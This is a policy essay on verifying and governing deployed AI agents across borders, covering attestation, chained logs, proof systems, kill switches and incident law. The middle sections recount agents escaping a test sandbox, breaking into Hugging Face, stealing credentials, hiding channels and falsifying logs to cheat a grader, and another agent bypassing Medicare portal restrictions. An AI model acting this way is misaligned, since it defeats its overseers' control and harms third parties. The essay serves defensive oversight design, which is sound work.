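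Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months, such as training a leading model. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), engineers ran Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, on eight H100 chips. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately.

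If "large-scale" starts at 2,000 chips running for two months, the threshold is about 2.9 million chip-hours. Eight chips running for the eleven minutes of the cyber case use about 1.5 chip-hours, or one two-millionth of the threshold. In a full year they would use about 70,000 chip-hours, or 2.4 percent of it. A stronger model that needed ten times as many chips would still run on only 80 at a time, far fewer than 2,000.

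This gap weakens most of the technical layers:

- **Sensors:** If they measure a 100-megawatt data centre's power use with a 1 percent error, a megawatt could go unexplained. That is enough for about a hundred eight-chip machines.
- **Chip registers:** Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. To have a 50 percent chance of noticing that at least one of eight chips was missing from 1.5 million, inspectors would have to check about 125,000.
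- **Workload classifiers:** Software can recognise AI training from signals such as power and network use with 95 percent accuracy, Ansari reports, but only when the owner isn't trying to fool it. Recognising training also doesn't help to find an agent that somebody finished training last year.

Other research leaves the same gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. Ansari found no comprehensive plan for governing the computing power that deployed models use. An agent may not even need its owner's chips, since Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a research prototype that runs its AI model on the computers it has broken into.

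Baker and colleagues think chip features and network taps might cover small deployments too. A developer could encrypt every copy of a model so that only approved chips could run it. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model inside one closely watched data centre. Both ideas could work for a model that has never left its developer, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

### Attestation step by step

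The outlook is better for a system that the applicant has declared. Attestation is cryptographic evidence that a particular piece of software is running on a particular machine. It usually works like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the secret key can create one.
2. As the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. For an AI agent, this should include the model, its tools, its filters and the settings that contain its limits.
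3. The inspectors send the chip a random number that they have never used before.
4. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprints and sends them back.
5. The inspectors check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the approved system. The random number proves that the answer is new and not a recording from last month.

If the company in the grid case had changed the frequency at which its controller opens the link from 48.7 to 48.8 hertz, the fingerprint would no longer match.

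Anyone who extracted the secret key could forge the answers on another machine. Inspectors also have to trust the manufacturer, which is difficult if the chip comes from the country they are inspecting. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that current versions give limited protection against skilled physical attacks and are usually impractical for the largest models. A grid controller may be small enough to avoid the size problem, but the military agent may not be. The military agent also receives its orders after it starts, so inspectors would need a record of what it did after receiving them.

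### Logs that reveal tampering

A log is good evidence only if its owner can't quietly rewrite it. Engineers can ensure this by chaining the entries together:

1. The gateway that controls the agent's connections records each one as an entry.
2. It calculates a fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint combined.
3. Every minute, it sends the latest fingerprint to the inspectors, who can't read the entries from it.
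4. When the inspectors later examine the log, they recalculate the chain and compare it with the fingerprints they already hold.

If the ministry deleted entry 500, every later fingerprint would change and the chain would no longer match. By the end of an eleven-minute operation, the inspectors would hold about eleven fingerprints that the ministry could not take back.

The agent should not keep its own log, because a chain can't reveal a connection that nobody recorded. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps fingerprint all the traffic, and the owner keeps the data. Inspectors can later demand any piece of the data, which a secure facility checks without showing it to them. The owner receives an exact copy of everything the taps send to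 the inspectors, which shows that the taps are not leaking secrets. The taps also change the timing of messages and rewrite their free fields, because the owner could hide information in either.

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their design relies on someone watching the building for untapped cables and doesn't address undeclared computers.

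They also calculate how many records inspectors would need to check. If an owner has falsified 0.1 percent of them, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record with 96 percent probability, however large the log is. Sampling can therefore detect repeated cheating, but it could easily miss a single harmful operation, like the one in which the clinic lost its appointment system. If one record in a million is false, the same 3,200 checks have a 0.3 percent chance of finding it. For the military agent, a sealed program should therefore check every entry instead of a sample.

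### Pilot projects in late 2026

Some of these tools are now in trials. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an article by the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a system that taps a rack of Nvidia chips and reruns work to check whether the results match. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices and publishes the results, including failures. The article gives no results from either.

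Anthropic's FlashProve, released on 2 November 2026, creates a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular reply. The provider first publishes a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then check a proof against that fingerprint without seeing the weights. A board could use these proofs to find out whether the model in service is the one its evaluators tested.

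Creating a FlashProve proof takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model, Help Net Security reports, while checking one for a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) takes about 17 seconds. One H100 can create proofs for about 110 tokens a second. At that rate, the proof for an agent that processed a million tokens during an operation would take two and a half hours, and the prototype handles only 1,024 tokens at a time. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) points out that the proof comes after the reply, so somebody may act on a false reply before it is checked. FlashProve might therefore suit the full log that the military must send to the board within 24 hours, but it couldn't stop a bad operation.

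FlashProve works on a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, so the ministry would also have to run that version. Otherwise, inspectors could mistake a rounding difference for a swapped model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version exactly matched those from the whole-number version. *Sable* (2026) presents another proof method, which is suitable for open-weight models but would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

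David (in Somerville) concluded in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (1 December 2026) that the technical tools were not ready to deploy, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. He says he is not an expert, but Ansari's ratings suggest the same.

### A checking plan for the grid controller

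The four grid states could check the controller mostly with methods that already exist:

1. Before the controller goes into service, engineers from all four states compare its wiring with the approved drawings and seal its cabinet, much as nuclear inspectors seal equipment.
2. The controller attests to its software every hour. The relay at each switch ignores its commands if the last attestation failed or is more than an hour old.
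3. The relays record every command in a chained log and send the fingerprints to the three neighbours.
4. After each emergency, engineers feed the recorded sensor readings into an identical copy of the controller and check that it makes the same decisions. They also compare the log with the neighbours' own measurements of frequency and power flow.
5. Several times a year, a neighbour's engineer visits at short notice or directs a live video tour.

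If the company secretly connected a second controller that opened the cross-border link, the neighbours' instruments would show the change at once. Every opening has to match a logged command from the approved controller, an old relay or a named engineer. There are only a few emergencies a year, so engineers can examine all of them.

The company could still alter the software just after an attestation and run the altered version for up to an hour before the next one. The frequency check in the relay, which works independently of the AI, would limit the damage.

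### A checking plan for the military agent

The plan for the declared agent could be almost as thorough:

1. Evaluators stationed at the ministry watch staff install the approved version and record its fingerprint.
2. The states that jointly issue the agent's daily key do so only if that morning's attestation matches.
3. A tap on the gateway keeps a chained log and sends the fingerprints to the board.
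4. Within 24 hours, a sealed program checks every operation against the limits on machines, time and countries.
5. Host states compare the ministry's notices with the records of their own servers.
6. Staff can speak privately to the evaluators, who may ask about undeclared agents but not about intelligence targets.

If the agent shut down the clinic's server, the fifth step should reveal it within a day or so, because the server's records would show an action that the authorisation forbids. Without that step, the clinic's country might never learn who was responsible.

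None of these measures would reliably reveal a second agent. The grid company needs access to particular switches to cause harm, and inspectors know where those are. But the ministry needs only about eight chips and an internet connection, which it could have in any office or rent abroad under another name. The effects may also stay hidden, as when an agent gains access to a network and leaves it unused. Inspectors could search the ministry's other buildings under managed access, but they would have little idea where to start.

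To find undeclared agents, the board would depend mainly on whistleblowers, national intelligence and the countries where the agents act. A country without a strong intelligence service could rely on a rival of the ministry to share its findings, though the rival might exaggerate them. The board should tell members that a clean inspection covers only the declared agent.

### Detecting agents from the outside

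The affected state can look for foreign AI agents without anyone's permission. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) studied how defenders could detect autonomous cyber operations from their effects on networks, platforms and AI services. They expect three difficulties. Agents can vary their code and behaviour, so defenders can't rely on recognising a known attack. An operation may use several models and cloud providers, so no single company sees all of it. And agents can attack many organisations at once, which would overwhelm security teams. If an agent runs an open-weight model on private machines, no AI company can see it.

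They propose five measures:

- **Agent identifiers:** AI agents that deal with critical infrastructure carry a credential that the operator can check and record.
- **Honeypots:** Defenders set up decoy systems that attract hostile agents and record what they do.
- **Automated triage:** AI systems sort security alerts so that people see the most serious ones first.
- **A common alert format:** Companies report suspicious agents in the same way, so that others can act on the reports quickly.
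- **A global exchange:** AI companies, cloud providers and others combine their evidence, because an attack may be visible only when somebody puts the pieces together.

An approval regime could combine the first two. Each approved military agent could carry an identifier that only the host state's cyber agency can read, so that the intruder doesn't learn who is following him. If every approved agent had to carry one, host states could treat any agent without an identifier as unapproved, whoever owned it. That would include hostile agents, which wouldn't carry one.

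Honeypots (decoy servers) could then show how common unapproved agents are. Suppose 1 percent of the servers an agent might enter are decoys, and it picks ten at random in each operation. It has about a 10 percent chance of hitting at least one decoy in one operation and a 99 percent chance over fifty. But an agent that follows one intruder from server to server doesn't pick at random and might never touch a decoy. A capable agent may also learn to recognise decoys.

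Mittelsteadt and colleagues admit that almost nobody has studied what agent attacks look like from the outside, and their measures are proposals, not tested systems. They list six questions that detection should answer:

1. Is an agent or a person acting?
2. Is the agent staying within its authorised limits?
3. Is its behaviour malicious?
4. What methods and models is it using?
5. Is this a single incident or part of a campaign?
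6. Who is responsible, and under whose authority is the agent acting?

The clinic's country might answer the first question from the speed of the commands, and part of the fourth from its server records. It could answer the second only if it had the text of the agent's authorisation. The sixth is the hardest, because the ministry, a rival government and a criminal gang could all be running the same downloaded model. If an approved agent did it, the country could settle the matter within a day from the ministry's log. If an unapproved agent did it, the country would have to find the culprit itself, because it would have no log to consult and no government would be obliged to answer.

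## Incidents, violations and withdrawal of approval

When an approved system exceeds its limits, somebody has to stop it, warn the affected state, find out what went wrong and decide whether to withdraw the approval. The founders should settle who does each of these things, and how fast, before the first incident. The deadlines below are illustrative.

| Step | Who acts | Military agent | Grid controller |
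|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The operator's monitors or the affected state | Alert within a minute of the first forbidden action | The relays raise the alarm at once |
| Stopping | The operator | Within a minute of the alert | The old relays take over at once |
| Notice | The applicant state | To the host state within an hour, even with partial facts | Automatic signal to the neighbours, then a call from an engineer within ten minutes |
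| Inquiry | Investigators from outside the operator | Logs within 24 hours, first report within 30 days | Log check within two days, first report within 30 days |
| Finding | Technical experts | Within 90 days | Within 90 days |
| Consequence | The member states | Suspension from the moment of the stop, and a vote within 30 days of the finding | The same |

The biggest AI incident of 2026 took far longer at almost every step.

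### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI's technical report explains that the company was measuring how well two of its models could hack, with some safeguards off, in a test environment that had no direct internet access. The agents escaped through an unknown flaw in a service that supplied software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and went to get them. The two companies' accounts give this sequence:

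- **27 June:** A monitoring tool detects agents probing OpenAI's internal network. The staff on call trace this to the hacking test and advise that there is no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over the package service and takes it offline. The tests resume two days later.
- **8 July:** Agents reach the internet through a different flaw.
- **11–13 July:** They break into Hugging Face, run code on 41 of its production workers and download four private code repositories.
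- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it.
- **19 July:** Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its own network.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company, which recognises two of them from its own investigation.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses its role.
- **23–29 July:** OpenAI shuts down the research models involved, including one version that it had overlooked.

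Hugging Face therefore published the news four days before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert on 27 June, but the people who saw it underestimated how serious it was. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that one of the company's teams had noticed agents getting forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the agents were doing. An approval regime should therefore make some stops automatic. If an agent contacts a machine outside its permitted range, the gateway should cut it off without waiting for anyone to judge how serious the contact is.

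Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that leading commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack during the company's own inquiry, because their safety filters could not tell an investigator from a hacker. The company used GLM-5.2 instead, a Chinese model that anyone can download. An affected state would need to have its own model ready before an incident, especially if the only good alternative belonged to a company in the applicant state.

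### Who would have told another government?

Hugging Face, an American company, reported the break-in to law enforcement. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after somebody had notified the FBI (cited in Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, The National (2026) could not establish whether the company itself had informed federal agencies, although a White House official told Reuters reporter Rozen that President Trump's technology adviser had been briefed.

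If the servers had belonged to another government, no treaty would have required OpenAI or Washington to tell it. Most existing reporting deadlines apply to the victim. EU law gives operators of important services 24 hours to send an early warning about a serious cyber incident, 72 hours to send a fuller notice and a month to send a final report, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). The EU's AI Act does require the developer to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, but only "without undue delay", which leaves room for interpretation. OpenAI filed such a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages, but the European Commission would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

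An incident in Australia shows how slow reporting can be without a deadline. On 18 June an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicine got around access restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It emailed a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. The agency took another five days to tell Australia's signals intelligence service, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

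The delay did little harm because the agent saw no patient records. But Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have found the breach without the email. He said the company had waited because it wanted more facts, but now thought it better to give notice with partial information (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Australia's government now plans a law that would require AI companies to report such incidents immediately and would create a regulator that could impose sanctions, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*.

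A deadline for the sender would have fixed only part of the delay. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin. Norway had sent notice weeks earlier, but it never reached the crews. Each member of an approval regime would need a contact point, staffed day and night, that can reach the people defending the network.

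The regime would also need a threshold for notification. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, and staff at a contact point will start to ignore reports if they receive one for every minor anomaly. A sensible rule would require notice when an agent has entered or changed a system without permission, but not when it has tried and failed.

### Accident, unauthorised action or attack

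A foreign AI agent inside a government's network can issue the same commands on the same server whether it is malfunctioning, an officer is using it without authority, a hacker has hijacked it, or its own government has ordered an attack.

In July, AI agents that were trying to cheat on a test left evidence that suggested espionage. They used stolen credentials, set up hidden channels and copied private code. They also falsified logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they continued because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. Investigators at Hugging Face could not have guessed this motive. The company's chief executive suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, Newsday reported, but a leading intelligence service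 could have been just as sophisticated.

Suspicious behaviour by a foreign agent proves little by itself, because what a government concludes from it depends heavily on how likely it already thought an attack was. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of every 100 intrusions by foreign agents are accidents and 10 are attacks, and that agents falsify logs in 20 percent of accidents and 80 percent of attacks. Agents would then falsify logs in 18 accidents and 8 attacks, so a government that found falsified logs would still be looking at an accident 69 percent of the time. If leaders instead assumed that half of all intrusions were attacks, as they might during a crisis, they would conclude from the same logs that an attack was 80 percent likely.

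Governments have suspected the wrong party after intrusions by human hackers. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers and officials suspected Baghdad. The culprits were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. Attackers can also plant false clues. Those who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics made their malware resemble North Korean work, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

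The affected state does not have to settle the question in minutes. Whatever the motive, it can block the agent, isolate its own machines and ask the suspected owner to stop the agent. If the activity ceases within a minute, the owner probably controls the agent. This does not show what the owner intended, but an owner who stops the agent on request and hands over the log looks much less like an attacker. The state can wait until it has seen the log before deciding whether to retaliate.

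### The US-China channel and older hotlines

To make that request, rivals need a line that someone will answer. At the end of President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, though the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence. Before the summit, negotiators had discussed warning each other about rogue AI anywhere in the world and about actions by an autonomous system that the other side could mistake for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*.

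The cyber case needs the second kind of notice. But VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* pointed out that the announcement left out what counts as an incident, how the channel works and which agencies run it. On 12 November the two governments were still developing the channel (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)), and no use of it has become public. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise Washington might learn from Beijing about an American agent in a Chinese network.

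Older hotlines have a mixed record. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a message between Moscow and Washington could take half a day to arrive in readable form. The two governments opened a direct teletype link the next year. It proved useful on 8 June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier that American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship, not join the war. The message was believable partly because Soviet forces could watch where the aircraft went.

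A cyber message is harder to check. In 2013 the United States and Russia added a communications link for cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. Russia denied interfering, and neither side could use the link to prove its case. Beijing has sometimes not answered. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official, and American officials had the same trouble over the Chinese balloon in 2023.

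Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, urge the United States and China to start talking regularly before an emergency. Monthly test messages would be an easy start. The sender of a real warning should also attach something the other side can check, such as the agent's identifier and the latest fingerprint of its log. A government that lied about an accident would then risk exposure when investigators opened the log.

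### Who can stop the system

By November, OpenAI had improved its ability to stop its models. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company said that a central system could end a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent taking three actions a second could take another 105 in that time, which is tolerable if the alarm comes early. But the order can reach only the copies that the central system controls. In July, the overlooked version was still running six days after OpenAI had reported the rest of that model family shut down.

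A company can give one executive such a switch because it owns everything the switch turns off. A government can also claim power over companies on its territory. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes an American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the homeland security secretary order models throttled or shut down. No military would give foreigners the same power over its defences, because a rival could use the switch just before attacking, or steal access to it.

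The founders could ask for a more limited switch for the military agent, one that cuts only its foreign connections and leaves it free to defend the ministry's own network. Each host state could hold a switch for its own territory. A hostile member could then protect intruders there by switching the agent off, but could not disable it elsewhere. The daily key that several states issue jointly also works as a switch, but more slowly, because the states stop the agent by declining to issue the next key.

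In the grid case, all three neighbours could hold a full off switch for the controller, because the old relays would take over. A mistaken stop would do little harm unless it came during an emergency. The engineers would therefore have to test the handover to the relays under load and protect the switch from saboteurs.

### Inquiry and uncertain findings

Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices examining why the agents behaved as they did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions. That is reassuring, but OpenAI let the investigators in voluntarily. The public knows about the incident only because two companies were willing to talk, as cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*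 points out. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The cep article recommends aviation as a model. Under the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it can send representatives. Investigators should publish a preliminary report within 30 days. They aim to prevent another accident rather than assign blame, which encourages people to tell them the truth. This model would work well for the grid. In the cyber case, the clinic's country would lead, but the ministry would not show it the agent's methods. The resident evaluators could use the log to answer that country's questions.

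Sometimes nobody will be able to tell whether an incident was a fault in the agent or a violation by a government. The evidence a board should require before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If leaving a faulty agent running would do nine times as much harm as suspending a sound one, the board should suspend the agent whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 10 percent. It should accuse a government publicly only when the chance of guilt exceeds 90 percent, if a false accusation would do nine times as much harm as letting a guilty government escape one. The same evidence could therefore justify suspending an agent immediately without accusing anyone. The board should be able to publish a finding of "undetermined" and keep the suspension in force until the applicant has fixed the gap in its records.

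False or poorly supported accusations do lasting harm. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons for use in South-East Asia, citing a "yellow rain" that refugees had described. Scientists who examined samples found they were largely bee droppings. The US government never withdrew the charge, and the dispute made later accusations easier to dismiss. Even a well-supported finding can be dangerous. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel started bombing Iran the next day. Iran accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack, and its cooperation with inspectors collapsed.

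### How existing regimes treat violations

The International Atomic Energy Agency can impose few penalties itself. Its Board can end technical help, but only the General Conference of all members can suspend a violator's privileges, by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation. For anything stronger, the Board has to refer the case to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in August 2002. The Board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the sites were exposed. The Board found Iran in breach again in June 2025, and the move to refer it to the Council came fifteen months later, in September 2026. By then, inspectors had already lost track of the enriched uranium.

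The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members suspend a violator's rights. They first did this in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15, after investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Syria lost its vote and its right to stand for the Executive Council, but it kept all its duties, including admitting inspectors. An AI regime should make the same distinction between rights and duties, so that a suspended ministry would lose its permission to act abroad but still have to hand over its logs.

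A state can also respond on its own under the law of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. A state is responsible for what its military does, even when soldiers exceed their orders. The applicant state would therefore owe compensation for an unlawful intrusion by its agent, whether the cause was a malfunction or a disobedient officer. OpenAI is a private company, so the United States would not normally be responsible for the Medicare breach unless it had directed or controlled the agent.

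If the responsible state refuses to stop or pay, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as withholding something it owes under a treaty. Countermeasures must aim to make the responsible state comply, not to punish it. They must be proportionate and must not involve force, and the injured state normally has to ask for compliance first. If the clinic's country retaliates against the wrong government, it has broken the law. This rule should discourage hasty retaliation, but it also favours attackers who hide well.

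### What could bind a major power

No board can force the United States or China to do anything, so the sanctions most likely to affect them are those that other states can impose without American or Chinese consent.

The simplest way to withdraw approval is to let it expire. If an authorisation lasts 90 days and then needs a fresh vote, a violator must win support to continue, and its allies cannot protect it by blocking a motion to punish it. The 2015 Iran agreement had a similar mechanism. Once triggered, it would restore UN sanctions automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, however, so the mechanism did not ensure compliance.

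Sanctions have worked better in trade law. When the World Trade Organization ruled against American steel tariffs in 2003, the European Union was ready to tax about $2.2 billion of American exports, and President Bush lifted the tariffs within weeks. The injured parties could lawfully impose a limited penalty by themselves. The United States has since stopped the organisation's appeals court from functioning by blocking the appointment of judges, so even this kind of sanction needs a court that the strongest member cannot disable.

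An AI regime could authorise each member to close its networks to the violator's agents. A ministry used to pursuing intruders through networks in nine other countries would lose that right in all of them. It could still break in secretly, but every host could then treat its agents as hostile. Losing permission would matter little to a military that never valued it. The regime would have more influence over the company that supplied the model, because members could exclude that company from government contracts.

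Compensation is probably easier to obtain than punishment. A 1972 treaty requires a state to pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, even if it was not at fault. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million without admitting liability. Applicant states could pay into a fund when they receive approval, and the fund could compensate the clinic within weeks, before anyone had decided whether the agent malfunctioned. The four grid states could set up a similar fund for blackouts and require the company's state to refill it before the company's controller goes back into service.

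## Sovereignty and national security exemptions

Governments may accept a compensation fund more readily than a foreign vote on how they defend themselves. Those that refuse such a vote usually appeal to sovereignty, a state's supreme authority over its own territory and affairs. The word covers three different claims:

- A state may defend itself without asking permission.
- A state controls what happens on its own networks.
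- No outsider may inspect a state's security services.

Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a state's right to self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and requires the state to report its actions immediately to the Security Council. Copying files is espionage, which governments don't normally treat as an armed attack, so the ministry in the cyber case could not rely on Article 51 to break into four servers abroad. A regime limited to cross-border effects would still leave the ministry free to disconnect the intruder at home.

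States refuse to admit inspectors mainly to protect secrets. Managed access and sealed yes-or-no checks can protect many of these secrets, but no known method finds a hidden second agent without a wide search.

A country's control over its own networks is a reason to have an approval regime. The clinic's country has the same authority over its servers as the ministry's country has over its own. If foreign agents can enter those servers without the country's consent, it has lost some of that authority, and a regime that requires consent would restore it.

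The grid case is less obvious, because the switch is in the company's own country but the blackout is in neighbouring ones. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled on a similar problem, after fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged farmland in the American state of Washington. It held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. The three neighbours could argue that the same principle applies to a blackout.

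### Is sovereignty a binding rule in cyberspace?

States agree that international law applies to their cyber operations, but they disagree about whether breaking into a foreign computer is unlawful in itself. Many hold that sovereignty is a binding rule that such an intrusion can violate. Others hold that sovereignty is only a principle behind more specific rules, such as the bans on using force and on coercing another state in its own affairs. In their view, an intrusion that breaks none of those rules is lawful.

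Britain most clearly supports the view that sovereignty is only a principle, which its attorney general set out in 2018. The Pentagon's chief lawyer came close to that view in 2020, but the United States has never fully committed to it. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada treat sovereignty as a rule, as does the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding guide to the law of cyber operations. Germany and Canada add that an intrusion with negligible effects does not violate it. The African Union took the strictest position in 2024, rejecting any minimum threshold of effects for unauthorised access.

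The ministry's eleven minutes look very different under these views, assuming that it has no other legal justification:

| What the agent did | African Union: any unauthorised entry counts | Germany and Canada: more than negligible harm | Britain: no separate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the servers and copied evidence | Unlawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Deleted the intruder's tools | Unlawful | Unclear | Probably lawful |
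| Shut down the servers, including the clinic's | Unlawful | Probably unlawful | Probably lawful |

Britain has said that disrupting essential medical services can be an unlawful intervention if it is coercive. The agent hit the clinic by accident and wasn't trying to coerce the clinic's government, so that rule probably wouldn't apply.

Autonomy makes these judgements harder to make. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, argues that autonomy raises no fundamentally new legal question. An autonomous agent is a tool, and the legal assessment depends mainly on its effects. A ministry therefore can't escape responsibility by blaming the software. Staff planning an attack generally know what effects to expect and can design the system to stay within the law. An automatic counterattack is harder to keep lawful, because the system would have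 to make complex legal and factual assessments itself. Mistakes could cause unintended damage or escalate a conflict.

After six minutes, nobody could be sure of everything the military agent would have to establish. It would need to know which country each server was in and who else used it. To justify its actions as a countermeasure, it would also need to know which government, if any, was responsible for the intruder. To plead necessity, it would have to show that breaking in was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger.

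Haataja defines autonomy as control that people exercise before they activate a system. If that is right, people should also make as many of the legal judgements as possible before activation, and a standing authorisation lets them do so. Consent also avoids most of the dispute over sovereignty, because an act that would otherwise violate a state's sovereignty is lawful if the state has validly consented and the act stays within the limits of that consent.

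If the third country had accepted the sample authorisation, which lets the agent copy evidence but not shut down a machine, then under all three views entering the server to copy evidence would have been lawful and shutting the server down would have broken the agreement. Members of an approval regime could settle the question among themselves this way, and Britain could keep its own view of the law towards non-members.

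### Exemptions that already exist

The European Union's AI Act is binding law in 27 countries, but Article 2(3) excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" and leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched. The military agent would be exempt, even if a private company ran it for the ministry, but a system that also did civilian work would be covered. The Act classifies AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk, so it would probably cover the grid controller. However, suppliers in that category normally assess their own compliance, and no foreign government votes on approval.

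The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention excludes national defence altogether. A state is also "not required" to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law. A state could therefore choose to apply the convention to an intelligence service's AI agent, but not to a defence ministry's.

National policies have similar gaps. Haataja notes that the American policy on autonomous weapons expressly does not apply to autonomous systems for cyberspace operations.

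The United States also obtained an exception when it accepted the Additional Protocol, the agreement that widened nuclear inspectors' access. It may deny inspectors access to activities of "direct national security significance" and to related places and information, and it decides when the exception applies. Others could accept this more easily because the United States already had nuclear weapons, and inspectors were not there to find out whether it was building them. In the cyber case, a similar exception would prevent the board from checking what it needs to check.

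States have long disputed who may judge national security claims under trade law. World trade rules let a state take certain actions that "it considers necessary" for its essential security. Russia argued that nobody could review its use of this exception, and the United States supported that reading. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that it could check whether the required circumstances, such as a war or other emergency in international relations, existed. It then accepted Russia's defence. When other panels ruled against American steel tariffs in 2022, the United States rejected their findings.

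The founders of an approval regime could limit the national security exemption to information. A ministry could refuse to reveal an exploit or the name of an intelligence target, but it could not exempt what its agent does on someone else's server. A neutral expert could check whether a withheld document contained a secret. Major powers might refuse to join on those terms, but if the exemption covered whole systems, the regime would have little to approve besides civilian grid controllers.

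A state can also withdraw from a treaty. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give three months' notice and explain those events to the other members and the Security Council, but neither can refuse the withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and claimed it needed to wait only one more day. The other members never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

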